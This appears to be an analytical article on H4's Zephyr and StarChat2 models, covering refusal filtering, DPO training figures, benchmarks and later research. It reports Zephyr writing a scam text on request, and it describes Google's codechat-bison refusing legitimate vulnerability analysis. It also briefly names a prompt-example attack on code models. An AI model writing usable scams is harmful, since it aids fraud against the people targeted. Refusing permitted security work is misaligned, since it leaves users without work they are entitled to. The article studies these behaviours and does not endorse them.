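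H4's full paper on Zephyr doesn't include a test of the filter either. It compares versions of the model with and without supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The filtering also cut the data from 1.47 million conversations to about 200,000, and H4 corrected faulty capitalization as well, so even a before-and-after score would have reflected several changes together.

Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider safety, and they show the model writing a scam text message on request both before and after DPO. The later version added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. Filtering the conversations had not kept moralising out of the finished model, and the disclaimer did not make the scam less usable. H4 thought adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO stage would probably make the model safer, but did not try it.

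Replicate's *zephyr-7b-beta* page has a copy of the model card with the same research-only advice as StarChat-beta's. H4's own card no longer includes that advice but keeps the warning about problematic text. The model has an MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use.

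## StarChat2's preference training and the reception of the series

H4 trained StarChat2 in two stages. It first fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B on example conversations, as it had done with the earlier base models. It then trained the model with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither of the earlier StarChat models had gone through DPO.

### Conversations and preferences from other models

H4 lists the five datasets used in the first stage in Hugging Face's *Model Card for starchat2-15b-sft-v0.1*. Code-Feedback contains programming conversations, orca-math-word-problems-200k contains maths problems with worked solutions, and SystemChat contains dialogues in which the assistant has to follow a system message. The other two, airoboros-3.2 and capybara, are more general. H4 describes StarChat2's training data as synthetic, meaning that language models generated it, whereas volunteers had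 written nearly all of StarChat-beta's conversations.

The training data also contained roughly thirty times as many sequences as StarChat-beta's. One pass took 910 steps of 128 sequences, or about 116,000 sequences. The validation loss was still falling slightly at the end of the third pass, from 0.664 to 0.661, so this stage shows none of the overfitting seen in StarChat-beta's training record.

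For the second stage, H4 used two sets of answer pairs, UltraFeedback and the Orca pairs, with about 73,000 pairs in total, judging by the step counts on StarChat2's Hugging Face card. GPT-4, rather than people, scored the answers in UltraFeedback, which H4 had already used to train Zephyr. People did not rank the Orca pairs either. The preferred answer came from an OpenAI model and the rejected one from Meta's Llama 2, on the assumption that the stronger model had given the better answer.

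StarChat-beta had appealed to businesses because it was trained on human-written data, which avoided OpenAI's restrictions on the use of its models' outputs. StarChat2 has the same licence but lacks this advantage.

H4 does not report filtering refusals or moralising answers from any of the seven datasets, and it does not repeat the claim that removing in-built alignment improves a model. The preference pairs could have made StarChat2 more or less likely to refuse risky requests, depending on whether the preferred answers complied with them. In February 2024, a month before StarChat2, H4 released a recipe for Constitutional AI, which can teach a model to refuse by having it criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. None of the datasets H4 lists for StarChat2 comes from that work.

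### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the problem that RLHF tries to solve. RLHF looks for a model whose answers earn a high reward, *r*, but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

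Here *x* is the request, *y* is an answer, *p*₀ is the probability the starting model gives to that answer, and *p* is the probability the ideal model gives to it. *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice because there are too many possible answers.

Solving the equation for the reward gives *r* = β ln(*p*/*p*₀) + β ln *Z*(*x*). DPO combines this with a standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and cancels out. What remains is a loss that a program can compute from the two models' probabilities:

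*L* = −mean of ln σ( β ln[*p*(*y*₊|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β ln[*p*(*y*₋|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ is the rejected one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability, and the mean is over all the pairs. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely.

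Unlike RLHF, DPO does not need a separate reward model or require the model in training to keep generating new answers for scoring. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as the usual form of RLHF at summarising and at answering single questions. DPO gives more weight to the pairs of answers that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

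They also recommend that both answers in a pair come from the starting model. If the answers come from elsewhere, the developer should first fine-tune the model on the preferred ones, so that its output is close to the text in the pairs before preference training begins. H4's pairs came from other models, and neither set of pairs appears among the datasets for its first training stage.

### Both kinds of answer became less likely

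H4 measured the implicit rewards on held-out pairs. The average was −0.9461 for the preferred answers and −2.7745 for the rejected ones, a margin of 1.8284. Both averages are negative, so StarChat2 is, on average, less likely than its starting model to write either kind of answer. The loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards, which can widen while both fall.

The card does not give β, but it can be calculated from the training table. Between steps 100 and 200, the average reward of the preferred answers fell by 0.307 while their log-probability fell by 6.14, so β must be 0.05. Dividing the final rewards by 0.05 shows that over the whole of training, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by about 18.9 and that of the rejected answers by about 55.5. For a 300-token answer, this means the probability of each token fell on average by about 6% if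 the answer was preferred and 17% if it was rejected.

The same arithmetic shows that before DPO, the average log-probability was about −267 for the rejected answers and −297 for the preferred ones, so the model favoured the rejected answers. After DPO, the averages were −322 for the rejected answers and −316 for the preferred ones. Part of the original gap may only reflect length, since each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, but the answers did not change during training, so length does not explain the reversal.

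When these answers become less likely, others must become more likely, and the card does not show which. The figures are therefore better evidence that StarChat2 learned to avoid the rejected answers than that it learned to write the preferred ones.

The preferred answer had the higher implicit reward in 76.6% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This measures agreement with the rankings in the data, which came mostly from GPT-4, not whether the model's code works. Accuracy was already 76.6% just after the first pass, and the second pass did not improve it. The margin between the two rewards also varied a lot from pair to pair. If every pair had the average margin, the loss would be about 0.15, but H4 reports 0.43.

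### "Techniques like RLHF"

H4 warns on the card that StarChat2 "has not been aligned to human preferences with techniques like RLHF". H4 probably carried this wording over from the StarChat-beta card, where it was accurate. It is inaccurate for StarChat2, which was trained with DPO, a technique like RLHF that solves the same problem more directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO implicitly keeps RLHF's limit on how far the model drifts from its starting version, by comparing the two.

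The sentence is defensible if the emphasis is on "human", because the preferences came from AI systems. But H4 did not usually limit alignment to human preferences. In the subtitle of its Alignment Handbook, it described recipes for aligning models with "human and AI preferences", and eleven days before StarChat2 it announced a recipe for another model under the name RLAIF, the variant of RLHF that uses AI feedback.

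StarChat2 learned to imitate conversations, but it also went through a training stage that can change how often a model refuses. A developer relying on the warning would conclude that it had only done the first. The warning could still be right that the model may produce problematic text when a user asks for it, because an answer can be preferred in a comparison for being helpful even if it is unsafe. H4 published no safety results for StarChat2 on the card.

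### Chat against code

H4 compared StarChat2 with two other open coding assistants on three tests, using each model's own chat format. MT Bench, which H4 also used for Zephyr, consists of open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scores the replies out of 10. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and the score is the percentage the model follows. HumanEval is the Python test from the earlier sections.

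| Test | StarChat2 | deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct | CodeLlama-13b-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 7.66 | 4.17 | 6.80 |
| IFEval (%) | 35.12 | 14.23 | 43.44 |
| HumanEval (%) | 71.34 | 80.48 | 50.60 |

H4 said it had trained StarChat2 to balance chat and programming, and the scores support this. DeepSeek's model has less than half StarChat2's parameters but solved about 132 of the 164 Python problems, compared with StarChat2's 117. It did much worse than StarChat2 at conversation and following instructions. Code Llama followed instructions best but wrote the weakest code. A programmer who only wanted short Python functions would have done better with DeepSeek's model, but one who also wanted explanations had good reason to choose StarChat2.

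Three models from three companies can't show that improving a model's chat reduces its coding skill, because their base models and data also differ. StarChat2's lead on MT Bench should also be discounted somewhat. GPT-4 judges that test and had ranked most of the answers StarChat2 trained on, so the model was partly trained to produce answers GPT-4 prefers. H4 gives no scores for the version before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from that second stage.

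### Press and research

Early press coverage was enthusiastic. In May 2023, Xinzhiyuan ran a headline saying that StarChat crushed Copilot and that programmers were wild with joy, though H4 had published no comparison with Copilot. Researchers provided better evidence over the following year and a half, mostly by including one of the first two StarChat models in a wider comparison.

In *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared StarChat-alpha with its base model, using a program to check the code, a comparison missing from H4's launch post. They asked 80 students who had taken a single programming course to describe 48 simple functions in English. OpenAI's Codex tried to write each function from the description, and students whose description failed could try again. The researchers then sorted 1,027 of the descriptions by whether they had worked with Codex and whether they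 were a student's first or last attempt, and gave them to other models.

| Pass@1 (%) | StarCoderBase | StarChat-alpha | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, had failed | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Last attempt, had failed | 6.7 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| First attempt, had worked | 65.3 | 63.6 | 44.8 |
| Last attempt, had worked | 51.7 | 51.1 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 30.4 | 30.0 | 48.1 |

H4's training made very little difference to how well the model wrote code. StarChat-alpha gained about two points on the descriptions that had failed and lost up to two points on those that had worked. The gain fits the idea that a model trained on conversations handles unclear requests better. These results are compatible with StarChat-alpha's large win in H4's own test, because Babe and colleagues put each description inside a half-written function, which suits a base model, whereas H4's AI judge scored replies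 to questions.

StarChat-beta's hardest outside test was in security. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) showed eight models 48 short programs, half with a security flaw and half with the flaw repaired, and asked whether each was vulnerable, using 17 different prompts. Depending on the prompt, StarChat-beta was right on 22 to 30 of the 48 programs, while random guessing would average 24. GPT-4 was right on 27 to 43.

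StarChat-beta's main fault was raising false alarms. In one part of the study, the researchers tested it on a program open to SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through a text field, and on a repaired version of the same program. With randomness switched off, StarChat-beta called both versions vulnerable in all ten runs of all six prompts. The smaller Code Llama models were about as bad, so this was more a weakness of open models of that size and period than of H4's training.

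The study also bears on H4's decision to remove refusals. Looking for flaws in code is legitimate work that sounds dangerous, and Google's codechat-bison sometimes refused to do it. With each of the eight prompts that included worked examples of vulnerable code, it answered for at most 36 of the 48 programs, and for the rest it replied that it was only a language model and could not help. StarChat-beta gave an answer in 811 of 816 cases. But the two smaller Code Llama models answered 815 and 816 times without having gone through H4's filter, so the filter was not necessary for this. StarChat-beta's answers were also right only 52% of the time, which made them of little use to anyone checking code for flaws.

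Other researchers chose StarChat-beta because it was well known and its open weights let them run or retrain it themselves. In *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023) tested it and four other models on explaining what programs do, including programs deliberately made hard to read. They described all five models as widely used and among the best available. In *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) used it to look for data races, bugs in which two parts of a program access the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. They also fine-tuned the open models in their study on examples of these bugs. They concluded that language models were a viable approach but were still worse than traditional tools at identifying the variables involved.

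Researchers were still using StarChat-beta in experiments in October 2024, sixteen months after its release. *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence* describes an attack through the worked examples in a model's prompt and tests it on two models, StarChat-beta and Code Llama.

### How open StarChat2 is

The European Open Source AI Index's *StarChat* page rates StarChat2 on how much its makers disclosed. The compilers credit H4 with publishing the weights, the preference data and an adequate model card. They also note that the OpenRAIL-M licence is not an approved open-source licence, and they found no paper on the model.

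Their harshest finding, that there is no training code, is wrong. On both the model card and Hugging Face's collection page for StarChat2, H4 refers readers to the Alignment Handbook. The handbook has scripts for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, along with recipes, each of which is a file with all the settings for one training run. The copy of the handbook's front page on Ecosyste.ms announces the StarChat2 recipe together with the model.

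Repeating the training exactly may still take some work. H4 stresses that the version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, matters for reproducing results. H4 trained StarChat2 with version 2.1.2, but the handbook now specifies 2.6.0, so a careful replication would have to start from an older copy of the handbook.

The compilers also state that H4 did not publish the data sources for the intermediate model, the version between the two stages, but H4 lists all five sources on that model's card. The index also overstates how easy StarChat2 is to try. It credits the model with access through Hugging Face's online service, but by May 2026 no provider on Hugging Face was running it, so anyone who wanted to use it needed their own hardware.

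### What came afterwards

A July 2026 copy of StarChat-beta's Hugging Face page lists 325 downloads in the previous month, while a May 2026 copy of StarChat2's page lists 74. The months differ and downloads don't directly measure the number of users, but the older model seems to have kept more of its audience, perhaps because it had become a standard baseline in research.

BigCode made its own assistant, StarCoder2-Instruct, from the same base model as StarChat2. The full title of *StarCoder2-Instruct* describes the method as "Fully Transparent and Permissive Self-Alignment", meaning that StarCoder2 generated the training examples itself. This avoided the dependence on OpenAI's models that H4 had accepted for StarChat2. H4's later recipes in the Alignment Handbook are mostly for general-purpose models, and several are for the small SmolLM family. The latest of those, from July 2025, is for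 a model that can reason at length before it answers.

The coding agents of late 2026 edit whole projects, run the code and correct their own mistakes, often finishing jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The StarChat models only write a reply, and the user has to check whether the code runs.
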